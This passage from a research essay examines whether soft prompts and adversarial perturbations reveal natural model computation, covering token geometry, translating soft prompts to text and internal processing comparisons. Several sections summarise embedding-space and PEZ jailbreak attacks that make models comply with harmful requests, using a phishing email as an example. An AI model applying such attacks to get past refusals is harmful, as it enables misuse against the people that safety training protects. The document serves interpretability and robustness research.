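If leftover responses were the whole explanation, adversarial perturbations would contain no information about natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class they had chosen, relabeled it as that class, and trained a new classifier on the resulting images. To a person, the new training set looked completely mislabeled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat".

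The new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labeled images. With random targets, it correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9%. Ilyas and colleagues also chose targets by a fixed rule, so that every dog image, for instance, was labeled "cat". This is a harder test, because anything the classifier learns from the visible dog will make it mislabel real dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

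"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Classifiers use them because training rewards anything that predicts the label. An adversarial perturbation that adds a cat's non-robust features to a picture of a dog therefore exploits patterns that the classifier also uses on normal images.

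The two-input classifier shows why leftover weights can't produce this result. Its adversarial examples, relabeled as in the fixed-rule experiment, are (1, −0.6) with target −1 and (−1, 0.6) with target 1. A new linear classifier trained on these two points from zero weights reaches weights of about (−0.74, 0.44). It misclassifies both clean inputs, giving (1, 0) an output of −0.74, for example. So if the perturbations in the fixed-rule experiment had exploited only leftover weights, its new classifier should have learned the wrong labels.

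Shamir and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation that doesn't need non-robust features. The attack pushes cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it. A new classifier trained on the displaced images, with their new labels, might put its boundary roughly where the old one was, between the displaced images and the clean ones, and so label clean images correctly. But the new classifier is not trained on any clean images, and the geometric explanation doesn't explain well why the new boundary should stop short of them.

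Some adversarial examples carry no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that can't teach a new classifier to label clean images. Those examples also failed to fool other classifiers, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often do, presumably because different classifiers learn similar features. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why some attacks don't transfer to other models. It attributes these failures to off-manifold artifacts specific to the model the attacker optimized against, and its method pulls attacks back toward the manifold to avoid them.

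We therefore can't tell whether a perturbation works through natural features just from the fact that it leaves the manifold, and the same could be true of soft prompts. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts transfer poorly between language models, which makes them look more like Nakkiran's examples. But this is weak evidence, because two language models can represent the same feature in different coordinates.

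### Where the comparison with text breaks down

The calculation with leftover weights requires a direction in which the data never vary. Language models probably have no such direction at their input. In the gpt-oss models, tokens outnumber the dimensions of the embedding space by about 70 to one. With that many tokens, the embeddings almost certainly include enough linearly independent vectors to span the whole space. No direction would then be at right angles to every token's embedding, and a linear model trained on all the tokens would have no leftover weights. This is inferred only from the sizes of the embedding tables, which don't show how evenly the embeddings cover the directions.

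A direction in which the training data barely varies could matter almost as much as one in which it doesn't vary at all. Suppose the second input in the earlier example is 0.01 or −0.01, unrelated to the target, instead of always 0. Training then shrinks the leftover weight by only 0.005% per step, so after 1,000 steps it has fallen from 2 to 1.9. Whether language models have such barely trained directions depends on how much their token embeddings vary in each direction.

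Combinations are a more serious gap. Consider a model with three tokens, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), that computes

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* + *c* × *a* × *b*

where *c* is a weight that training can change. The tokens span the plane, so every direction has some training data. But *a* × *b* is 0 for all three tokens, which means that *c* never affects the output during training and gradient descent never changes it. If *c* starts at 3, it stays at 3. A soft prompt vector of (1, 1) then produces 5, although adding up what the model learned about each input separately would give 2. The model has seen both features, but never together in one vector.

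The example is again an inference about what could happen, not a measurement of a real model. Real language models use the same weights for many purposes, so training on one combination of features also limits what the model can do with others. But untrained behavior doesn't require vectors outside the token set, since real tokens in a sequence that nobody would write can also combine features in untrained ways.

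An attacked image also has a correct label. A dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog, so classifying it as "guacamole" is a mistake. A soft prompt vector far from every token has no agreed meaning, so no particular response to it is right or wrong. Image research also mostly concerns small changes, while researchers often set no limit on how far the optimizer can move a soft prompt.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, provide some evidence from language models themselves, though it concerns later-layer activations. They studied the J-lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. It averages how the final layer responds to small changes in that state, including changes that natural text wouldn't cause. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, someone could alter a model's off-manifold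 responses, and so the J-lens reading, without changing the model's outputs on natural data. They also trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the reading while leaving the outputs the same.

In models that nobody had tampered with, however, the J-lens worked substantially worse when restricted to on-manifold changes. The off-manifold responses had been helping it reveal the model's normal processing. Mackey and colleagues conclude that these responses aren't arbitrary, because training and the network's limits shape them, but that it is hard to guarantee what information they preserve.

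## How far soft prompts lie from real tokens, and whether text can replace them

Robinson and colleagues studied four open models and found evidence against the idea that a model's token embeddings lie on a smooth surface. Calling a soft prompt off-manifold suggests that such a surface exists and that the prompt lies off it. If the surface did exist, distance from it would be a natural measure of how unusual an input is.

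### A test for a token manifold

Their test starts from one token and counts how many other token embeddings lie within a distance *r* of it. On a smooth surface with *d* dimensions, the count grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ, at least over short distances, so

log(count) = *d* × log(*r*) + constant

and the slope gives the dimension. Suppose 10 tokens lie within a distance of 1, 40 within 2 and 1,280 within 4. The first doubling of the distance multiplies the count by 4, or 2², and the second by 32, or 2⁵, so the estimated dimension jumps from 2 to 5. A manifold has the same dimension throughout, so a jump too large to be chance is evidence against a manifold near that token.

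Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure, a fiber bundle, which can have more dimensions up close than from farther away, much as a strand of spaghetti is solid up close but looks like a line from across the room. In a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as the distance grows but can't rise, so a jump from 2 to 5 would also rule out a fiber bundle. Every model except Pythia6.9B had at least one token that failed this test.

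| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Estimated dimension near a token (lower quartile, median, upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 20, 389, 531 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 9, 48, 220 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2, 108, 235 |

Only about one token in a thousand led to a rejection. At the significance threshold of 0.001, testing every token separately without correction would produce nearly as many rejections by chance. Better evidence comes from the most extreme token in each model, which has a p-value between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ after adjusting for multiple testing, and from the wide spread of estimated dimensions in three of the models.

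The test can only reject a manifold, so the remaining tokens are not evidence for one. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest distance to test by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and even where the test rejects a manifold, one that bends more tightly than they assumed could still fit the data. They expect prompts containing the irregular tokens to produce less stable output, but they leave testing this to future work.

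Without a well-defined surface, researchers can still measure how far a vector is from the nearest token.

### Speech vectors far from every token

Kielian and colleagues made this measurement for the vectors that their adapters produce from speech. For each speech vector from 200 recordings, they found the token embedding with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The median similarity was between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the language model and speech encoder. For real tokens and their nearest neighbors, the median was between 0.55 and 0.63.

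A random vector would come almost as close to a token as the speech vectors did. If *N* directions are scattered at random in *d* dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln *N* / *d*)

In one comparison, Kielian and colleagues measured speech vectors against 163,983 tokens from Gemma-2-2B, whose embeddings have 2,304 dimensions. The formula gives about 0.10 for a vocabulary of that size and dimension, and the speech vectors' medians were 0.12 to 0.135. The formula is only a rough yardstick because real tokens are not scattered at random.

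In the same comparison, when the tokens were pooled with 12,000 speech vectors, no token had a speech vector among its ten nearest neighbors, and only two speech vectors had a token among theirs. This agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that soft prompts and natural language occupy different regions.

The models nevertheless transcribed new recordings accurately. Gemma-3-4B had the lowest error rate, 2.98%, but it also trained on images, so vectors outside the token set are normal inputs for it. Two models trained only on text also did well with the same speech encoder, with error rates of 3.24% for Gemma-2-2B and 4.33% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the speech vectors were about 13 times as long as a typical token embedding. A model therefore doesn't need image training to use vectors far from every token. Kielian and colleagues didn't test whether image training helps, and the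 three scores can't isolate its effect because the models also differ in size.

The words in a transcript come from the recording, so this is evidence about how models process their input, not about hidden knowledge. It is still a reason not to dismiss a soft prompt's results merely because its vectors are far from all tokens.

The same measurements help show whether a language model's input has directions that training barely touches. Kielian and colleagues ranked the 2,304 directions of Gemma-2-2B's embedding space by how much of the tokens' squared length lies along each. The top 64 directions held 27.9% of it and the bottom 1,152 held 26.5%, so an average direction in the bottom half held about a nineteenth as much as an average one in the top 64. In the earlier two-input example, where training barely changed the leftover weight, the ratio was one to 10,000. Gemma-2-2B's token embeddings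 seem to use most directions a fair amount, although an average can hide a few much weaker ones. The speech vectors had 48% to 49% of their squared length in the bottom half, so they used the directions that tokens use least much more heavily than tokens do.

### Vectors near tokens

Kielian and colleagues also tried to reuse a speech adapter they had trained for one language model with a second model. They fitted a linear map that sends each token's embedding in the first model close to the same token's embedding in the second, then passed speech vectors through it. One version of the map put the speech vectors about as close to tokens as tokens are to each other, with median cosines of 0.42 to 0.63, but the second model still couldn't transcribe the speech.

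Kielian and colleagues had no more success with maps trained on text, which let the second model copy out a passage from the first model's embeddings. These maps left the speech vectors far from tokens, with cosines of 0.12 to 0.20. They tried 113 combinations of adapter and map without fitting the map to audio, and all 628,167 transcripts had a word error rate of at least 50%. But when they trained a map on an adapter's own speech vectors, the second model could transcribe the speech, with a word error rate of 3.22% in the best case. For Gemma-3-4B, the vectors from these successful maps were still far from tokens.

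Even a vector that lies nearest to the correct token may not work as that token. Kielian and colleagues overwrote rows of Gemma-3-4B's embedding table with rows mapped from Gemma-2-2B, using two ways of fitting the map. For tokens held out of the fitting, 98.6% of the rows from one map and 97.5% from the other landed nearest to the correct token. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the model scored 77.2% with the first set of rows, almost as high as the original model's 78.6%, but only 54.1% with the second, little better than guessing.

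In embedding-space attacks, by contrast, vectors stay close to the original tokens but have a large effect. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested defenses against attacks that optimize the embeddings of a harmful request until the model starts to comply. In the successful, unrestricted attacks they examined, the optimized vectors had almost the same length as the originals, and their cosine with the originals was very close to 1.

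This left Easley and Farquhar little room to weaken the attack by limiting distance, so they limited how many coordinates of each vector the attacker could change. With Gemma 2 2B, attacks on the original model and on versions with older defenses often succeeded even when the attacker controlled only one coordinate in 32. As with adversarial images, many small changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

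Together, these experiments cover every combination of near and far, success and failure:

| Input vectors | Cosine with a token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech vectors in the model their adapter was trained for | 0.11 to 0.14 | Accurate transcripts |
| Speech vectors after a map trained on text | 0.12 to 0.20 | No usable transcripts |
| Speech vectors after a map fitted to token embeddings | 0.42 to 0.63 | No usable transcripts |
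| Successful embedding-space attacks | Close to 1 | Answers the model is trained to refuse |

Distance from tokens therefore doesn't by itself show whether an input is informative. A distant vector can carry information that the model uses reliably on new inputs, and a vector almost identical to a token's embedding can make the model act very differently than the token does.

### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens

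The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token. The embedding attacks suggest that this can fail badly. If an attacked vector has a cosine similarity near 1 with the original token's embedding, that token is almost certainly still the nearest. The replacement would then give back the original request, which the model refuses.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can spell almost anything. They chose five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic, and 62 texts unrelated to them. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. For each pair of task and text, they trained a soft prompt for GPT-2 to minimize

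task loss + *γ* × (squared distance from the text's embeddings) / *L*

where *L* is the number of vectors and *γ* sets how strongly the text attracts them. They started each search at the text's own embeddings.

The resulting soft prompts worked almost as well as those trained without the second term. On film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the nearest tokens matched the chosen text with a score of 98 out of 100. On news topics, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.3%, with a match of 97. The nearest tokens to one soft prompt for sorting news spelled an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts, yet the model still classified 89.2% of the topics correctly with that prompt. Another soft prompt, for rating film reviews, matched a piece of computer code.

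Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether or not the chosen text accurately described the task. The method worked less well with only four vectors, whose nearest tokens matched less than 60% of the text. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion, though both are small by current standards.

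Each token is the nearest to infinitely many vectors, and the model can respond to those vectors differently. The toy model with the tokens "the" (0, 1), "cat" (1, 0) and "sat" (2, 1) is an extreme example. The nearest token to (10, −11) is "cat" by distance, cosine or dot product (the measure Khashabi and colleagues used). But the toy model uses only the first number of each vector, which is 10 here, 1 for "cat" and at most 2 for any token. Khashabi and colleagues add that a deep network has many layers in which to amplify small differences in its input, which would explain why their soft prompts could stay close to the text. In image models, too, a vector trained to represent a concept such as black Labradors can work much like an adversarial attack on the part of the model that processes text.

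Since Khashabi and colleagues chose the misleading texts, their experiment shows only that nearest tokens can be uninformative. A few of their soft prompts contained hints of the task. In one for rating films, the last words, "passive sheep", had become "terrible sheep".

An ordinary soft prompt can be just as hard to read, even when a text with the same effect exists. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a four-vector soft prompt that imitated the instruction "Be concise." on Gemma 3 4B. The soft prompt removed 97% of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. The tokens nearest to its vectors were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Their cosine similarities to the vectors were around 0.09, about what a random direction would produce in a space of that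 size.

So the right translation was two words long, and the nearest tokens gave no clue to it. Other methods can do better. For example, a model can sometimes describe its own soft prompt in words, although *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that a small model did this only when the question kept the context in which the soft prompt was trained.

### Training a translator

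Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts into instructions. For each of 539 language tasks, such as summarizing text or writing questions, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a copy of the same model to take a soft prompt as input and produce the instructions that people had written for its task. To test the translator on new tasks, they generated ten translations of each soft prompt, kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and used it as an ordinary text prompt on the test examples.

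Each answer's score was its overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, about 32% as much. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that only asked for a best guess. The translations worked just as well on GPT-4o mini, which suggests that they didn't depend on quirks of the original model.

Human-written instructions scored only a little higher than the translations, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat them. Most of the gap is therefore between soft prompts and plain instructions of any kind. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples, so it could pick up the exact format and wording of the expected answers, which a score based on overlap rewards. A text prompt that included some of those examples might have narrowed the gap, but Kongsomjit and colleagues didn't test one, so the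 32% doesn't show that text can't express two thirds of what a soft prompt does.

Some translations were nearly right. One task was to decide whether one sentence could be the result of another and answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator produced both labels correctly but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. Other translations were completely wrong. For a soft prompt that made the model rate film reviews on a five-point scale, the translator wrote instructions for sorting sentences into invitations, requests for retweets and general information.

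The translator could also leave out important parts of what a soft prompt does. Its training examples described each task but not how to do it, so it never learned to describe which features of a review a soft prompt makes the model use.

Another approach is to make soft prompts readable during training, as Patel and colleagues tried to do. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that such methods usually reduce performance. This could mean that readable text can't do everything a soft prompt can, or that requiring readability makes good prompts harder to find.

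### Why a failed translation proves little

Suppose a soft prompt gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, and every attempt to translate it produces text that the chatbot refuses. There may be no text with the same effect, or the translation method may have missed it. How much the failure says depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. If that probability is *q*, and the method is never wrong about having found an equivalent, then

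odds that a text exists after a failure = odds before × (1 − *q*)

The conciseness example suggests that *q* may be close to zero for nearest tokens, so a failure would hardly change the odds. If a method with a *q* of 0.8 failed, the odds would fall to a fifth of what they were.

Researchers could estimate *q* by training soft prompts to imitate many known instructions and counting how often a method finds text with the same effect. This estimate might be too high for other soft prompts, because one trained to imitate an instruction may be easier to put into words than one trained to force a harmful answer.

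How well text attacks work also depends on the amount of searching. Easley and Farquhar ran one called PEZ, which optimizes vectors but replaces each with the nearest token's embedding before every run through the model, so it tests real text throughout the search, not only at the end. A standard version made Gemma 2 2B comply with only about 2% of harmful requests. Their stronger version, with 60 adversarial tokens, many more optimization steps and ten attempts per request, succeeded on 57% of requests with the larger Gemma 2 9B. The two figures come from different models, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but judging by the 2% result alone would badly underestimate what text can do.

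The search may also cover the wrong kind of text. A translator trained to write clear instructions would be very unlikely to produce anything like Patel and colleagues' "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". An equivalent text could also be much longer than the soft prompt, as in the coin experiments.

Sometimes, however, no text of the same length can replace a soft prompt. If a model with the gpt-oss vocabulary always picks the most likely next token, one-token prompts can lead to at most 201,088 different continuations, but there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token continuations. With suitably chosen weights, a transformer could produce any of these from a single vector, and almost none of those vectors would have a one-token equivalent. This argument doesn't rule out equivalent longer prompts, since there are as many ten-token texts as ten-token continuations. It also concerns what a transformer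 could do with specially chosen weights, not what training usually produces. But Genewein and colleagues found that in their small networks, both trained and untrained, soft prompts changed activations in ways that tokens could not.

Finding text that reproduces a soft prompt's effect is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. If some text makes the chatbot write the phishing email, the model has that capability, even if the text is gibberish with no obvious relation to the soft prompt. Repeated failures are persuasive evidence that no equivalent text exists only if the same method reliably finds equivalents for comparable soft prompts known to have them.

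## Whether soft prompts and text are processed in the same way

Text that has the same effect as a soft prompt may produce it through different steps inside the model. Every input passes through the same weights, so "different processing" means that the inputs activate different units, change the activations at different layers or rely on different components. Most comparisons so far have found large differences between soft prompts and text. But the model can also process two ordinary prompts for the same task quite differently. The training method also affects how closely a soft prompt's processing resembles that of text.

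### Which units become active

In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues compared soft prompts with text in OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two models that are tiny by current standards. The models had to complete facts, for instance by naming the continent an island belongs to. For each type of fact, the researchers tested prompts written by people, strings of five real tokens found by automated search, and soft prompts of five vectors. On OPT-1.3b, the human prompts got 28.8% of answers right, the searched strings 46.1% and the soft prompts 58.0%. The optimizer learned from about 1,000 examples of each type of fact, so some of its advantage may come from learning which answers are common.

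To compare the processing, they looked at units in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the model that transform each position separately. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they tried, such as different islands. For any two prompts,

overlap = 100 × (units active for both) / (units active for at least one)

On average, prompts of the same kind had an overlap of 33% to 66%, and prompts of different kinds 13% to 26%. Overlap is the number of units that both prompts activate, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. For example, if each prompt activates 1,000 units and 400 of these are the same, the overlap is 400 out of 1,600, or 25%. If both prompts activate the same number of units, prompts of the same kind share roughly half to four fifths of their units, and prompts of different kinds share a quarter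 to two fifths.

Overlap in the units that two prompts activated also did not predict how often their answers matched when one was a human prompt and the other a soft prompt. On OPT-1.3b, the correlation between overlap and matching answers was 0.60 for pairs of human prompts and 0.53 for pairs of soft prompts, but −0.03 for mixed pairs.

In Wikipedia text, the units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words in both models, while those typical of soft prompts responded mostly to punctuation, fragments of code and unusual characters. It is puzzling that the soft-prompt units would help a model name the right continent. Kervadec and colleagues conjecture that many of these units together nudge the output toward the right topic, through connections that arose by chance in training.

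The low overlap is weak evidence that the model processes soft prompts and text differently. The score falls whenever one prompt activates many more units than the other. If a human prompt activates 500 units and a soft prompt activates the same 500 plus 1,500 more, the overlap is only 25%. The score also counts every active unit, whether or not it affects the answer. Finally, the searched strings also had a low overlap with human prompts, although they consist of real tokens, so unnatural text is enough to produce much of the difference.

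Overlap between different kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models might process human and machine-made prompts more similarly as they grow, but they tested only two small models from one family, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Ordinary prompts differ too

The human prompts in that study were paraphrases of each other, so they could be expected to activate similar units, as they did. A fairer baseline for soft prompts is the overlap between two very different ordinary prompts. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) provides one by comparing written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with lists of worked examples.

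They studied attention heads, the several components in each layer that carry out attention. They recorded a head's average output while the model did a task successfully from examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded one. If the correct answer became much more likely, the head mattered for that task. When the task was given as an instruction, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text instead.

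The 20 heads that mattered most for instructions and the 20 that mattered most for examples had only four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. But on the scale that Kervadec and colleagues used, the overlaps are only 11 and 21. Their scores are for feed-forward units rather than heads, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a low overlap doesn't show that a soft prompt is unnatural, because two ordinary prompts can also have a low overlap.

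Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, chose heads differently and found much more overlap between those for instructions and those for examples. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembled and selected the heads whose words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one head's output translated to "cities" both when the prompt was "The capital city of Japan is" and when it was a list of countries with their capitals. Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples had 73% of these heads in common on average.

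Yang and colleagues then copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt that doesn't indicate the task, such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples, but outputs from a related task, naming currencies, didn't have this effect. Copying restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, and Yang and colleagues by whether their output named the task. A model could represent the task the same way under both kinds of prompt and still rely on different heads to identify it. Yang and colleagues accept that the heads they found are only part of the mechanism.

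Yang and colleagues also found that prompts that led to wrong answers tended to activate these task heads more weakly, and that strengthening the heads' outputs corrected some of the errors. This suggests one way that soft prompts could outperform human-written ones, by activating the same heads more strongly than any natural phrasing does. If so, soft prompts and text would share an important step even if most of the units they activate differed. The study tested only text prompts, but these heads are obvious candidates for testing the idea with soft prompts.

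### Where in the model soft prompts act

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, compared soft prompts with both instructions and examples, using the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to classify sentences that another model had written. Each sentence had a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. For every layer, they measured how well the activations separated the categories:

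capacity = number of categories / *D**

Here *D** is roughly the number of dimensions a random projection of the activations must keep for a flat boundary to separate one category from the rest. With five categories, a *D** of 50 gives a capacity of 0.1. If the categories are easier to separate and *D** is only 25, the capacity is 0.2.

They took this measurement in two places. One was the average activation over the words of the sentence, which reflects how the model reads it. Examples made the categories easier to separate there, with a peak around layer 12 of 32, and instructions had little effect. Soft prompts acted mainly on later layers.

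The other place was the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. There, instructions began to raise capacity around layer 8, while soft prompts took effect later than both instructions and examples. In the final layers, capacity was higher with soft prompts than with instructions but lower than with examples, even though soft prompts gave more accurate answers than examples did. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts work mostly by improving how the model converts its activations into an answer. A soft prompt for one task also made the categories of the other two tasks harder to separate, so that a soft prompt for sentiment, for example, made topics harder to tell apart.

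This need not conflict with Kervadec and colleagues' finding that soft prompts activated unusually many units in the first layer. A prompt can activate many extra units without making the categories easier to separate, and capacity measures only how separable they are. The task may also favor effects in late layers, because the model only has to pick one of five words, and much of what a soft prompt can improve is choosing the right word in the right format.

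Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, studied a harder task on a larger model. They trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make a 20-billion-parameter model answer as it did after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured the difference between the two versions' outputs with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. The soft prompt reduced the divergence by about 87%, from 0.225 to 0.030. The main change was that the model checked its intermediate results more, writing "But" and "Check" more often and "So" and "Thus" less.

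A soft prompt can affect an answer by two routes. The tokens of the answer can attend to it directly, or it can change how the model reads the question, which then affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. The soft prompt kept 80% of its improvement when only the direct route was open, and 33% when only the route through the question was open. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly duplicate each other. This fits Kirsanov and colleagues' finding that soft prompts do little to change how a model reads a sentence. But Zhang and colleagues' result comes from a single soft prompt, and they didn't block the same routes for a written instruction, so it doesn't show that text works differently.

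Zhang and colleagues compared the soft prompt's effect with that of text. Two instructions to check each result closed at most 2.1% of the gap, and they conclude that the soft prompt doesn't contain a message that words could express. Two instructions are too few to support that conclusion. A text prompt that included some of the training examples might have done much better, as with the soft prompts that Kongsomjit and colleagues translated.

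### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

In all the soft-prompt experiments above, the vectors had no grammatical role. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a small study published as a web post in April 2026, tested whether this matters. It compared the standard four-vector soft prompt that imitated "Be concise." on Gemma 3 4B with a second four-vector soft prompt that had the same target. During training, the second prompt filled the blank in a short sentence such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." or "Please ___.", and the sentence changed from step to step. Because the text supplied the command, the vectors only had to supply its content. The second prompt closed 99% of the gap to the instruction, compared with 97% for the standard one.

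Judged by behavior, then, the two were almost the same. To compare them internally, the study used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation *h* as a sum of directions from a long list:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The directions *d* and the constant *b* are the same for every activation, while the strengths *z* change. Training pushes almost all the strengths to zero, so only a few directions contribute to each activation. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it most. For example, one feature in Gemma activates on text about conciseness and summaries.

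The table shows how many of the features active at layer 17 for each target were also active for the soft prompts. The last target was a dramatic literary style, which the study produced by adding a vector to the model's activations rather than by giving an instruction.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by the standard soft prompt | Shared by the soft prompt trained in a sentence |
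|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 (0.9%) | 36 (6.8%) |
| Answering in Spanish | 210 | 10 (4.8%) | 27 (12.9%) |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 (0.6%) | 73 (2.0%) |

A soft prompt that produces the same behavior as a text prompt may therefore be processed differently. The standard soft prompt imitated "Be concise." almost perfectly but shared less than 1% of its features. For the literary style, the soft prompt trained in a sentence shared more features than the standard one but imitated the style less well, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76%.

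The training setup partly determines how similar the processing is. The five features that the standard soft prompt shared with "Be concise." were mostly detectors of noise and anomalies. The soft prompt trained in a sentence shared 36, including the one for conciseness and one for length and brevity. It also activated a feature that responds to verbs in commands, which fits its position in training. Training in a sentence therefore recovered some of the instruction's most relevant features, but more than 90% of the instruction's features were still missing, so the study's conclusion that this training recovers the instruction's internal features is too strong.

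Sparse autoencoders can also miss what a soft prompt does. These autoencoders were trained on activations from ordinary text, so they may have no features for other states. For the standard conciseness prompt, the approximation error at layer 17 was about 50 times as large as for random tokens, while for the one trained in a sentence it was close to that of random tokens. So the standard soft prompt put the model in a state that text rarely or never produces, and the features describe that state poorly. The model's later layers may or may not use the part that the features leave out. If they don't, the divergence doesn't affect the computation that produces concise answers.

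The study also prompted the model to describe each soft prompt's instruction. For the standard conciseness prompt, the answers included "Rewrite." and a garbled sentence that mentioned being concise. For the one trained in a sentence, every answer was right, and one was "Be concise." The difference was even clearer with the soft prompts for answering in Spanish. For the standard one, the model described the instruction in Spanish, without separating the idea of answering in Spanish from doing so. For the other, it produced "Please respond in Spanish." *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the method also worked for a soft prompt that made the model give wrong answers.

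All of this comes from one model and a handful of targets. Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that training context matters, but it covers only behavior. They trained a separate soft prompt for each of four subjects, then used all four at once. Putting unrelated text before the soft prompt in half the training examples raised the combination's average score from 64.5 to 66.6.

### Vectors that work as words

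Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had already trained vectors inside sentences in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using requests that end with "Give me a ___ answer." and replies that have the desired quality. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that models can describe such words because of this sentence, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't test that by training a word without one.

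They taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven words for qualities such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. Using these words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training replies. Then they asked the model what each word meant and tested its descriptions by using them in place of the word. Long descriptions, which a stronger model had condensed from the answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap on average. The best single synonym for each word closed only 39%.

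Some of the synonyms would make no sense to a person. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word meaning "single-sentence". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never received the learned vector. The effect therefore doesn't depend on that vector and must come from something both models learned about the English word.

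These results are good evidence that ordinary text can often do much of what a learned vector does. They are weaker evidence that the model processes the two in the same way, because the test compares only the replies. A description could make the model flatter the user through different features from those the new word activates. The descriptions also vary in quality. A learned word that made the model use "like" more often closed 103% of the gap, while its long description closed only 32%. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model sometimes made up new words when they asked it about a learned one, so a description needs testing before anyone relies on it.

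*Concept Tokens* (2026) suggests that learned words use what a model already represents. It trained one embedding to stand for the Eiffel Tower and another for a fictional tower in Montevideo. With the first, the model answered questions about the architect and location, completed analogies and wrote accurate summaries. With the second, its answers fit the general theme but often included made-up names, dates and heights that contradicted the text used to train the embedding. A single vector seems much better at activating an existing concept than at storing a new one. If so, the Eiffel Tower vector probably produces some of the same internal representations as the tower's name, although only a comparison of activations could confirm this.

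The evidence for shared processing is thus strongest for vectors that replace a word in a sentence and stand for something a short phrase could express. A soft prompt that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email usually has neither property. Like the standard conciseness prompt, it doesn't replace a word in a sentence, and no plain phrase is known to have the same effect, since an attacker who knew of one would use it instead. Unless someone examines the activations, we can learn little from such a soft prompt about the steps by which text would get past the same refusal.

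## When an unnatural internal state says something about natural computation

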